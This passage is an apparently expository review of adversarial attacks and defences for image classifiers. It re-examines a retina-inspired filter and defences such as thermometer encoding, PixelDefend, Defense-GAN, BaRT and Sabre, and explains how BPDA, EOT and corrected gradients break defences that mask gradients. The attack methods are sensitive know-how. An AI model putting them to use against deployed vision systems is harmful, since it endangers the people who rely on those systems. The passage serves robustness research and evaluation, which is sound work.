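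The 2018 paper also offers some evidence that the filter is close to a blur. In the detailed simulation, a cell's response to its surroundings closely resembled a narrow Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.74, though with a heavier tail. The measurement captures only the linear part of the response, so it could have missed nonlinear behaviour in the detailed model. The simplified filter leaves out the ion channels that would have caused much of that behaviour.

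### The first test

Yue and colleagues trained three standard image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG19 and Inception V3, on filtered greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The filter stayed fixed during training. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.015, or nearly 4/255. PGD took 30 steps of 0.0012 within a radius of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255.

They then repeated the experiment with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They added the noise to the training images before filtering, but not to the test images. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

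| Backbone behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, noise training | PGD, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

JPEG compression and rounding to eight levels did far worse: accuracy fell to roughly 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. Some of the noise-trained figures come close to the baseline of about 89%. Yue and colleagues describe noise training as giving a reliable gain, averaging about 20 percentage points, but nearly all of it came from two of the three networks. The third, VGG19, lost one point under FGSM and gained less than one under PGD.

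These figures depend on how the team made the adversarial images. According to the methods section, they "feed the clean images to models to produce the adversarial samples", then apply the filter and record the accuracy. The team had computed and saved the filtered training images in advance. The same section states that the filter takes no part in backpropagation, so the attack is front-end-blind.

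The attack left out the filter's gradient and also computed the backbone's gradient on sharp, unfiltered images. The backbone was trained on blurred images with stretched contrast, so this gradient may not reflect how it behaves on the images it receives in use.

The procedure follows Guo and colleagues, who also trained networks on transformed images and attacked them without the transformation. JPEG compression and rounding were weak defences in their experiment too, but with the better transformations the networks still classified up to 50% of the attacked images correctly.

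The retina filter does much better than JPEG and rounding when the attack ignores all three. Part of the gap may be real, because the filter can remove more fine-grained change. But JPEG at the quality setting used here, 75 out of 100, alters a picture only slightly, so a backbone trained on such images gets almost the same input as an ordinary network, and its gradient on an uncompressed image should still be useful to the attacker. The retina filter changes the picture more, so a gradient that ignores it is probably less accurate. Front ends that change their input most therefore have an advantage in a front-end-blind test, whether or not they make the model harder to fool.

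Yue and colleagues also found that the filter beat adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven. An adversarially trained network has no front end to ignore, so the same procedure attacks it with its full, correct gradient. When Guo and colleagues compared their own front ends with adversarial training, they acknowledged that their defences had an advantage because the attacker did not know the transformation.

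### A larger radius and less damage

After noise training, PGD did less damage than FGSM to ResNet50 (by 7.4 percentage points) and Inception V3 (by 5.5 points), even though PGD was allowed twice the radius. The two attacks did almost the same damage to VGG19.

Athalye and colleagues explain such a result by saying that the iterative attack has become stuck. That explanation applies to white-box attacks, which try to raise the loss of the model under test. Here PGD was raising the loss of the backbone on unfiltered images, and it may have done that very well while still producing changes that the filter removed. FGSM follows the gradient only once, so it has less chance to adapt its changes to a model without the filter.

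The step size may have contributed. PGD took 30 steps, and a pixel needs 25 in the same direction to move the full radius of 0.03, so it falls short if more than two steps go the other way. To move further than FGSM's 0.015, it needs at least 22 steps in the same direction. If the gradient's signs kept changing, PGD could have altered the images less than FGSM did, despite its larger radius. The published accuracies are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

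*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) checked for this anomaly in models that sample an image unevenly, as the retina does. Five-step PGD was at least as successful as the equivalent FGSM attack in every comparison, and the paper concluded that masking was probably not an issue. Yue and colleagues' noise-trained networks would have failed this check, although passing it does not prove a model robust.

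### The search for the nearest decision boundary

Yue and colleagues suggested a geometric explanation for their results, in which the filter places each image at the bottom of a deep well that an iterative attack cannot easily escape. Part of their evidence came from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the predicted class. DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, moves the image there and repeats the process until the prediction changes. It needed on average more than ten times as many iterations against the filter as against the other defences.

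DeepFool also used the backbone's gradient on unfiltered images, and the team applied the filter only to check whether the prediction had changed. DeepFool's steps become very short as the image approaches the backbone's decision boundary. If the classifier still labels the filtered image correctly there, the attack keeps taking tiny steps near the backbone's boundary rather than the defended model's. One would expect this mismatch to produce a long search, with or without a well.

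The recorded distances have a related problem. If DeepFool had not succeeded after 100 iterations, the team recorded the size of the change at that point as an approximation of the smallest successful change, even though it had not fooled the defended model. The measurements would need repeating with the filter's gradient before they could support a claim about the shape of the model's decision boundaries.

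### The filter as a 600-step network

For the second test, Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a recurrent neural network, which applies the same operation again and again. They called it the Shallow Retina Block, or SRBlock. Each repetition advances the simulation by half a millisecond:

new voltage = old voltage + (Δt / C) × (leak + neighbour currents + photocurrent)

Six hundred steps cover the 300 milliseconds. The weights come from the cell's physical constants, and training does not change them. Standard software can backpropagate through all 600 steps and the peak-taking and rescaling around them, so an attacker can get the gradient of the whole defended model.

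The team followed this gradient backwards through the steps and found that it first grew and then shrank around the steps where the voltages peak. The equations suggest that this is because each cell adds to the gradient at the step where its voltage peaks. Almost no cell peaks in the last 360 steps, so almost no gradient enters there. Going backwards from step 240 to step 120, the gradient builds up as each cell's peak adds to it. Before step 120, little is left to add, and the leak removes at least 2.3% of the remaining gradient with each step.

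No single step can enlarge the largest entry of the gradient that passes back through it, so the gradient does not grow until it is useless, as the gradient of a repeated operation can. It shrinks but does not vanish, because each pixel affects the photocurrent at nearly every step. The gradient can therefore reach the pixel directly from the steps around the peak, without passing back to the start of the simulation.

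When Yue and colleagues gave this gradient to FGSM and PGD, both attacks succeeded. The adversarial noise resembled the noise from an attack on an unprotected network, and the unusual decision regions they had seen with the filter no longer formed. They write that the robustness was lost. The main text gives no accuracies for this test and refers to a supplementary figure, S3, which the posted paper does not include. Success could therefore mean an accuracy of 0% or of 30%, and any accuracy above what the undefended network keeps under the same attack would be real protection from the blur.

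The paper's introduction describes the result differently, saying that the filter's advantages disappear when the gradient passes through the SRBlock during training. But the SRBlock's weights are fixed, and the backbone's weights receive the same updates whether or not backpropagation continues into the filter. The extra gradient is useful only to an attacker, who wants to change the pixels. The discussion section, which describes giving this gradient to FGSM and PGD, makes more sense of the result.

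### Masked, or left out?

Yue and colleagues conclude that gap junctions "mask the true gradient through nonlinear operations". The first test gives no evidence for this, because the attack didn't use the filter's gradient. Any front end that changed the image enough could have produced a similar result. The second test counts against the idea, because ordinary backpropagation through the retina filter was enough for the attack. With rounding and the ripple, an attacker needs a substitute gradient, because the gradient of rounding is zero and that of the ripple is misleading.

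A purely linear front end can serve as a control because it has no nonlinear operations that could mask the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a blur that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it. Their attack searched for the smallest total change that would produce a chosen wrong label. When they computed the attack without the blur and then blurred the images, 80% of the adversarial images stopped fooling the classifier, because they had only just crossed the decision boundary. To make images that still fooled the classifier after blurring, the attack had to make changes three times as large.

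Carlini and Wagner then attacked the blur and the network together, treating the blur as an extra first layer. The average change needed for a successful attack was no larger than without the blur. So a linear front end can look like a strong defence when the attack ignores it, yet add no robustness when the attack includes it. Carlini and Wagner measured the size of the smallest successful change, whereas Yue and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed radius, so the numbers are not comparable. But the pattern is the same, and leaving the filter out of the attack is enough to explain it.

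Yue and colleagues also expect the real retina to be highly robust, because its ion channels, dendrites and chemical synapses make it much more nonlinear than the SRBlock. Nonlinearity alone does not imply robustness. The ripple front end was strongly nonlinear at small scales but gave no protection once the attacker ignored its slopes. A real retina may still remove harmful changes, but someone would have to show that directly.

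### Does a lack of feedback protect the eye?

The team's second explanation is biological. The visual cortex sends no feedback to the retina, and they suggest that this protects the visual system. Similarly, the filter in their model receives no gradient from the backbone.

An attack does not need such a signal inside its target. The attacker computes the gradient beforehand on a copy of the model, and the target only processes the finished image. Adversarial images can fool a camera that runs a classifier, even though the camera performs no backpropagation while in use. To attack the eye, the attacker would need a good enough model of the retina and of whatever processes its output. Building one is hard, but feedback from the cortex would not make it easier or harder.

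Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried something close to this attack. They put a simulated retina in front of ten image classifiers, which blurred each picture more towards the edges to match what the eye can resolve away from the centre of gaze. This layer was differentiable, so they could send the attack's gradient through it. They made images that fooled the classifiers and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. The attack radius was 32 or 40 brightness levels out of 255, depending on the condition, which is about four to five times the usual radius.

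In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make the classifiers label it a dog, with cat and dog as the options. They picked the attack's target more often than chance in all three groups of images. In another condition, one of the options was correct, and people made more mistakes on adversarial images than on unaltered ones.

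To test whether the added noise simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same noise upside down before adding it. Each person could take part with more than one group of images. Accuracy was lower with the noise the right way up in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and image group, so the pattern of the noise mattered as well as the amount.

These people's retinas had real gap junctions and received no feedback from the cortex, yet the images still influenced them. The images generally did not fool people with unlimited time to look. Elsayed and colleagues think that feedback and sideways connections in the visual system may be part of the reason, since a brief glimpse leaves little time for them to act. Another possibility is that, given more time, the brain works too differently from the classifiers for the images to transfer. If the first explanation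 is right, feedback within the brain helps protect people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lacking feedback makes them safer.

The experiment provides less evidence of how much the simulated retina helped the attack. The team tried the attack without the retinal layer on only one picture, of a cat, which then looked less like a dog. They suspected that the layer was important but called this test preliminary. Their layer also modelled uneven sharpness and left out gap junctions, so the experiment did not test Yue and colleagues' filter.

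### A front end that has to stay secret

The first retina test applies to an attacker who knows the backbone but not the filter. In *Blind Pre-Processing*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) build a defence on that assumption. They accept that front ends which obscure the gradient fail once the attacker knows them, so they propose keeping the front end secret.

Rakin and colleagues' hidden layer applies the smooth function tanh to each pixel, standardizes the mean and spread of each batch of images, or does both. The system then rounds the result to 15 levels and writes each level as a row of zeros and ones, a format called thermometer encoding. The attacker is allowed to know the backbone's architecture, weights, gradients and training method, but not to see inside the hidden layer or send images through it. The researchers propose building the layer from electronic gates that look alike whatever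 they compute and work only with a secret key. They estimate that even a very simple layer would have about 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

Against a version of PGD designed for this kind of encoded input, the defense with tanh as the hidden function had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.1% after ordinary training and 86.6% after adversarial training, at a radius of 0.031. The 86.6% is well above the figure for the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, but that model faced attacks with full access. Thermometer encoding without the hidden layer scored 43.5% and 83.6% in the same two tests, so the hidden tanh function added about three points each time.

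The defence relies mostly on secrecy, which is weaker than the number of keys suggests. Rakin and colleagues allow the attacker to have the training data both before and after preprocessing. With these pairs, the attacker can copy the function without knowing the key. Tanh is trivial to copy because it treats each pixel separately, and an ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour. A table with 256 entries describes the whole function, and a few images would probably be enough to fill it in. Shifting and scaling by batch is harder to copy exactly, since the result depends on the other images in the batch, but the attacker still has only a shift and a scale to estimate.

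Hiding tanh would also do little against FGSM or PGD, because its slope on pixels from 0 to 1 is always positive, between 0.42 and 1. The rounding and encoding that follow do interfere with the gradient, and both were published techniques.

The ban on sending images through the layer is also difficult to enforce. The paper's example of a practical use is a self-driving car, which has to run its own front end with the right key. Anyone can put a sign in front of the car's camera and watch what the car does. Querying the model this way is slow, but the key does not prevent it.

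A leaked front end is also harder to replace than a good key, because the defender has to choose a new function and will usually have to retrain the backbone on its output. The retina filter's equations and constants are already published, along with the SRBlock that makes its gradient available, so the filter cannot be kept secret.

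## Attacks that replace the front end's derivative

The attacks got past Yue and colleagues' SRBlock because it provided the retina filter's exact gradient. Many front ends do not provide one. Rounding and JPEG compression have no useful gradient, and other front ends draw random values or run a long search before producing an output. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for these cases and tested them on nine defences from a single conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that an attacker could not use directly, and the new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

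### Real forwards, approximate backwards

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) needs a second function, ĝ, which behaves much like the front end g but has a usable derivative. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real front end on the current image x to get u = g(x).
2. Run the backbone on u, compute the loss and backpropagate as far as u. This gives v, the slope of the loss for each number in u.
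3. Pass v back through ĝ instead of g. The result is Ĵᵀv, where Ĵ is the Jacobian of ĝ at x.
4. Use the signs of that result for an ordinary PGD step.

For most front ends, g(x) is close to x, so the obvious choice for ĝ is the identity function. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so step 3 can be skipped, as in the earlier calculation for rounding.

Replacing the derivative takes very little code. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library of attacks, includes a wrapper that swaps the derivative of any front end for that of another function. The attack needs extra steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack.

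The attack uses the substitute ĝ only to guide its search. The real front end and backbone determine whether an image is adversarial, so a successful attack exposes a failure of the defended model even if ĝ is crude. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or ĝ may have misdirected the search.

### Why the forward pass stays real

Using ĝ in both the forward and backward passes gives an exact gradient, but for a function that is no longer the defended model. If ĝ is the identity, the attack becomes front-end-blind.

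Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the attack radius is 0.10, and the front end darkens the pixel by 0.03, so g(x) = x − 0.03. The derivative of g is 1, the same as the identity's, so the backward pass contains no error. The backbone misclassifies the image only when the pixel it receives is within 0.02 of 0.56, and its loss rises steadily as that pixel approaches 0.56 from either side.

An attacker who replaces the front end with the identity in both the forward and backward passes stops raising x at 0.56. The real front end maps this to 0.53, and the defended model classifies the picture correctly. If the attacker instead keeps the real front end in the forward pass and uses the identity only in the backward pass, the loss is still rising at x = 0.56, so the attack continues to 0.59. The front end maps this to 0.56, and the backbone misclassifies the picture.

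*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* likewise explains that the real front end is kept in the forward pass because the attack needs true loss values. In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, replacing the front end in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

### Front ends that draw random values

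A front end that crops or resizes at random gives a different gradient every time. A change that raises the loss for one crop may do nothing for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore aims to raise the average loss over all the values r that the front end might draw. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

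∇ₓ E[L(h(gᵣ(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(h(gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(h(gᵣᵢ(x)), y)

E stands for the average over r, and r₁ to rₖ are the values drawn at this step. If the front end is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw and averages the results.

Averaging even a handful of draws can make the signs that PGD follows correct much more often. Suppose the true average slope for a pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten draws 85% of the time, and the average of thirty 97% of the time.

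Expectation over transformation (EOT) is sometimes unnecessary against random front ends. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* found that most of them have too little randomness to withstand ordinary PGD.

Averaging reduces the variance of a gradient estimate but does not correct a bias in direction that is the same on every draw. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about attacks that work from a model's scores, though it still uses EOT as one of its tests. The same limit applies to BPDA with a poor substitute derivative.

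### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine proposed a method for detecting adversarial images and did not present it as a defence.

Two of the nine were forms of adversarial training, and the re-test did not reduce their claims. The other seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. This is gradient masking that follows from how somebody built the defence, as opposed to masking that a network happens to learn. They distinguish three types:

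- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because an operation such as rounding has no useful derivative or because the computer's arithmetic fails. BPDA is the remedy.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random values drawn at test time, and EOT deals with them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long repeated computations. The attacker can replace the whole computation with BPDA, or search only among images that the front end would leave unchanged, so that the gradient never has to pass through it.

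Five of the seven defences were front ends. The sixth was the detection method, and the seventh randomly switched off units inside the network. The table gives the results for the front ends. The attacks on thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend used a radius of 0.031. The attacks on the other two front ends had a limit on the root-mean-square change over all the pixels instead.

| Front end | Images | Original test | Re-test | Method |
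|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations (strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | 70% to over 95% | 55% | BPDA |

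With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds. The output doesn't have the same shape as the image, so the identity is not available. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each entry instead, equal to the pixel's height above the threshold and zero below it. Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives the code. (The paper says rounding down, which would make every entry zero, but the attack needs only the slope.)

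The ramp is a crude substitute because its slope is 1 for the entries that are already on and 0 for the rest, including the next entry up, which brightening the pixel would switch on. Using it still reduced accuracy to 1% at a radius of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy against the attack its designers had used to train it, a PGD variant made for encoded inputs. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. Athalye and colleagues blame the training attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. The original results already showed a sign of this weakness, because a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did. Rakin and colleagues also tested their secret front end with a PGD variant for encoded inputs,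 so their 86.6% may be inflated in the same way.

Guo and colleagues' transformations required different attack methods. Using the identity's derivative was enough for JPEG compression and rounding, and EOT alone was enough for random cropping. The two strongest transformations, total-variation minimization and quilting, are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. Total-variation minimization drops pixels at random and fills the gaps with a smooth image that fits the remaining pixels, while quilting rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs.

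Not knowing the random values made little difference to the attacker, because the attack needs only their distribution. Guo and colleagues had called this ignorance "particularly crucial" to a strong defence. Every attacked image received the wrong label that the attacker had chosen for it. The size of the change is unclear, because the paper gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in its text but 0.005 in its summary table.

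Random resizing scales a 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defenders had tested an attack optimized over a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". EOT draws a few new combinations at each step, so it doesn't need to try them all and cannot overfit to a fixed set. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

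PixelDefend uses an image-generating network to shift each picture slightly towards one to which the network assigns a higher probability. Its designers had ruled out an end-to-end attack because the gradient would vanish as it passed through the network and would take too long to compute. BPDA avoids both problems by not differentiating the network. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

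### The one that partly survived

The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time. Defense-GAN trains a generator that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it searches for the z whose picture is closest to that image and sends the generated picture to the backbone. The generator is meant to produce only natural-looking digits, so the attacker's changes should disappear.

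The designers had attacked the defense by backpropagating through every step of its search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, this fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time. Such an attacker could replace the digit altogether, so a rate this low is a sign of a broken gradient.

Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. They adjusted z directly, so they differentiated the generator only once and left out the search. The attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the defence would have 0% accuracy.

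Given one of these adversarial pictures, the real search settles on a slightly different one, and the attack no longer works. The 45% came from running BPDA on the real search. The defence's remaining robustness therefore comes from errors in the search, not from the principle that was supposed to make it safe. The experiment does not show whether those errors are a real obstacle to an attacker or whether a better substitute derivative could get past them.

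### Moving the pixels

Several of these attacks worked because g(x) was close to x. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a front end for which this assumption fails. It should also preserve the backbone's predictions on clean images, have no derivative, and be hard to approximate with any differentiable function.

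Their front end first compresses the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, much as JPEG does, but sets the coarseness of each component by comparing clean and attacked images. It then warps the image by stretching or squeezing each cell of a grid by a random amount of up to 15%, reassembling the cells, and cropping or padding the result to the original size. Each pass drops 20 to 30% of the pixels and moves more than 90% of the rest. The outputs of two passes over the same photograph have a root-mean-square difference of 0.22. The unmodified backbone still recognised 95 of 100 photographs that it had classified correctly without the front end.

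BPDA with the identity can fail completely even against a front end that gives practically no protection, such as one that shifts the whole picture one pixel to the right. Input pixel i then affects the loss through the slope vᵢ₊₁, but the identity gives it vᵢ. If the backbone's slopes along a row alternate between 1 and −1, these two values have opposite signs, so the attack changes every pixel in the wrong direction. An attacker who knows about the shift can take the changes that work on the backbone alone, move them one pixel to the left and, except at the edge of the picture, do all the damage that was possible without the front end.

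BPDA with the identity produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 2% of images against Qiu and colleagues' front end, at a root-mean-square change of 0.05. Adding EOT with 30 draws raised this to 7%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to imitate the front end and used the network's derivative in place of the front end's, as the designers of an earlier defence had done. This attack failed on all 100 images tested.

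These rates make the front end look stronger than it is, because an attack that aims for one label out of a thousand can miss that label and still cause a misclassification. Accuracy under BPDA and EOT fell from 95% to 58%, so the attack caused about five times as many errors as it produced target labels. Qiu and colleagues expected similar protection against attacks that accept any wrong label, but they did not test it.

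Their results also suggest that the gradient was poor. Using anywhere from 2 to 40 draws made little difference, although more draws should have helped if random scatter were the obstacle. This would be expected if the substitute were consistently wrong. FGSM, with a root-mean-square change of only 0.03, left 53% accuracy, while the long attack with BPDA and EOT left 58% despite being allowed a larger change. The five-point difference could be chance with 100 images, and neither attack was trying to lower accuracy as such, but a much stronger attack should have done clearly more damage.

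The compression step probably adds little, so most of the resistance to BPDA presumably comes from the warping. The compression builds on feature distillation, a version of JPEG tuned to resist attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested feature distillation against an attacker who could query the defended model and train a copy of it. On CIFAR-10, feature distillation did about as well as no defence or worse, except for a 13.8% improvement in one setting.

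The front end in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) runs a PGD attack on each incoming picture before classification, which moves its output away from its input. BPDA produced adversarial images when this inner attack had too few steps, but failed when it had more. Extra steps also make the front end harder to approximate, so BPDA's failure could reflect robustness, masking or both.

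### When the substitute is worse than none

Imitation networks, which failed against Qiu and colleagues' front end, have also performed poorly elsewhere. That attack was modelled on the test of BaRT, a 2019 defence that applies a random selection of transformations, such as blurs, crops, noise and colour changes, to each image in random order. BaRT's designers trained a network to imitate each transformation, attacked using those networks' derivatives, and reported that BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

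In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and changed only the derivative. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a radius of 16/255. One version of the defence used 26 transformations, and the other used only the 21 that have exact derivatives.

| Derivative used by the attack | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable |
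|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks (identity for a few) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity throughout | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% (all exact) |

The imitation networks worked less well than simply ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further. The researchers had also trained the networks on untouched images, but the attack fed them images that other transformations had already altered. When several imitation networks are applied in sequence, a single bad one can also spoil the whole gradient.

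An attack can fail even with correct derivatives. Sitawarin and colleagues built a stronger defence of the same kind, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings for robustness. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under ordinary EOT with exact gradients and 6.3% under their improved attack.

The improved attack averages the backbone's raw scores over the random draws before computing the loss, which makes the gradient less noisy. It also gives more weight to the gradient through the network's shortcut connections and combines several running averages of past steps. Each of these changes mattered; without the running averages, for example, accuracy stopped falling at 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, which may be why CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) says BaRT went unbroken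 for three years because of its complexity.

AutoAttack did even worse than ordinary EOT, leaving the model with 85.5% accuracy. It usually stops as soon as the model makes one mistake, and with a random defence that mistake may be due to chance.

A failed BPDA or EOT attack, even a standard one, therefore does not by itself prove that a defence is robust. The attack may fail because of a simple bug. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reduced the accuracy of the Sabre defence to 0% by changing one line of code. Some random front ends may still provide some real protection. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy against their best attack at 8/255. Under the same conditions, an ordinary network kept none and adversarial training kept 45.3%.

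The results for BaRT also suggest how to attack Qiu and colleagues' front end. Once the random values are fixed, warping only copies or blends pixels, so it has an exact derivative. An attacker could use that derivative for the warp, substitute the identity for the compression, and average over the random draws with EOT. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) proposed a similar attack on ME-Net, a front end that hides random pixels and reconstructs them. The proposed attack approximates the reconstruction and differentiates the rest exactly. Qiu and colleagues mention approximating only part of their front end as a possible future attack.

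It is uncertain whether EOT would work against the warps, because the attacker needs one set of changes that survives most of them. However, EOT reduced accuracy to 0% against random resizing, which varies its output almost as much (a root-mean-square of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for the warps). Nobody seems to have independently re-tested Qiu and colleagues' front end, so the 58% still rests on attacks that probably used the wrong derivative.

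## Defences re-tested after the gradient computation was corrected

Qiu and colleagues' front end includes rounding, so a tester had to replace at least part of its derivative. Other defences used only differentiable operations, but their published tests used a wrong gradient or omitted the defence's gradient. When later researchers computed the gradient correctly, standard attacks usually worked.

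### Two early cases

The denoising network in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* cleaned ImageNet photographs before they reached a standard classifier. At an attack radius of 4/255, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 14.5% to 75.2%, a point below the 76.2% on clean images. At 16/255, it raised accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2%. The attacks were FGSM and a four-step version of it. The paper called them white-box, but they were computed without the denoiser, and the paper acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. The denoiser had also been trained on the same kinds of attack against the same classifier.

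The denoiser is differentiable and uses no randomness, so it can be attacked end to end. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every attacked image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. They argue that security against an attacker unaware of the defence has no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

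The other early case is a whole network rather than a front end. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took their idea from the branches of nerve cells, which often respond like switches. They added a training penalty that pushed each unit into the flat, or saturated, part of its response curve, where a small change in input hardly alters the output. On handwritten digits, FGSM at a radius of 0.25 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 97.6% to 0%, but reduced the equivalent saturated network's accuracy only from 97.01% to 94.43%, although that network had never trained on adversarial images.

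Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and examined their gradients. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

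The remedy was to reduce the gain of the units (the steepness of their response curves) only while computing the gradient. Suppose a sigmoid unit, whose output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), receives an input z of 40. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output is exactly 1 and the computed slope is 0. With a quarter of the gain, the output barely changes, to 0.99995, but the slope is now about 0.00001, which the computer can store and which is enough for FGSM because it uses only the gradient's sign.

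Brendel and Bethge then tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. Its accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM and 1.7% under the corrected version. They could not be certain that the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's networks because they did not have the code. But one FGSM step was enough against their own network, so saturation is unlikely to give much real protection.

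### Sabre, one line at a time

Sabre is a front end designed to filter adversarial noise out of images. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted its paper for 2024. Carlini found signs of a faulty test in the published results, which included over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey one, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes it will be right about 10% of the time.

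The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Sabre's designers attributed this to the front end removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

The fault was in Sabre's test code, which wrapped the filter in BPDA even though the filter was differentiable. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that removing the wrapper reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a radius of 8/255.

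Sabre's designers answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version with an additional rounding step. The code rounds more coarsely when the perturbation radius the defence is meant to withstand is larger. At 8/255 it rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1, and above 0.08 it rounds them to 0 or 1. The designers had written a "differentiable rounding" function for this step so that an attack could use its derivative, but the derivative had the wrong sign.

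This can happen with a function as simple as x − sin(2πx)/π, a smooth approximation of rounding to whole numbers (used here as an illustration, not Sabre's own formula). The function's slope, 1 − 2cos(2πx), averages 1 but equals −1 at every whole number and is negative over a third of the range. Where it is negative, an attacker who follows the exact slope moves the pixel the wrong way, much as with the ripple.

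After Carlini added a BPDA wrapper, the attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images but only 21% of handwritten digits, where the preprocessing rounded every pixel to black or white. The rounding probably does provide some real protection. At the usual perturbation limit for digits, 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0. The attacker can flip only grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white.

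A later version used plain rounding, which has a slope of zero. Measured accuracy under attack was then about 90%, because the attack had no gradient to follow. Carlini commented out one line and accuracy fell to 0%. In the last version, the gradient had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so he reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

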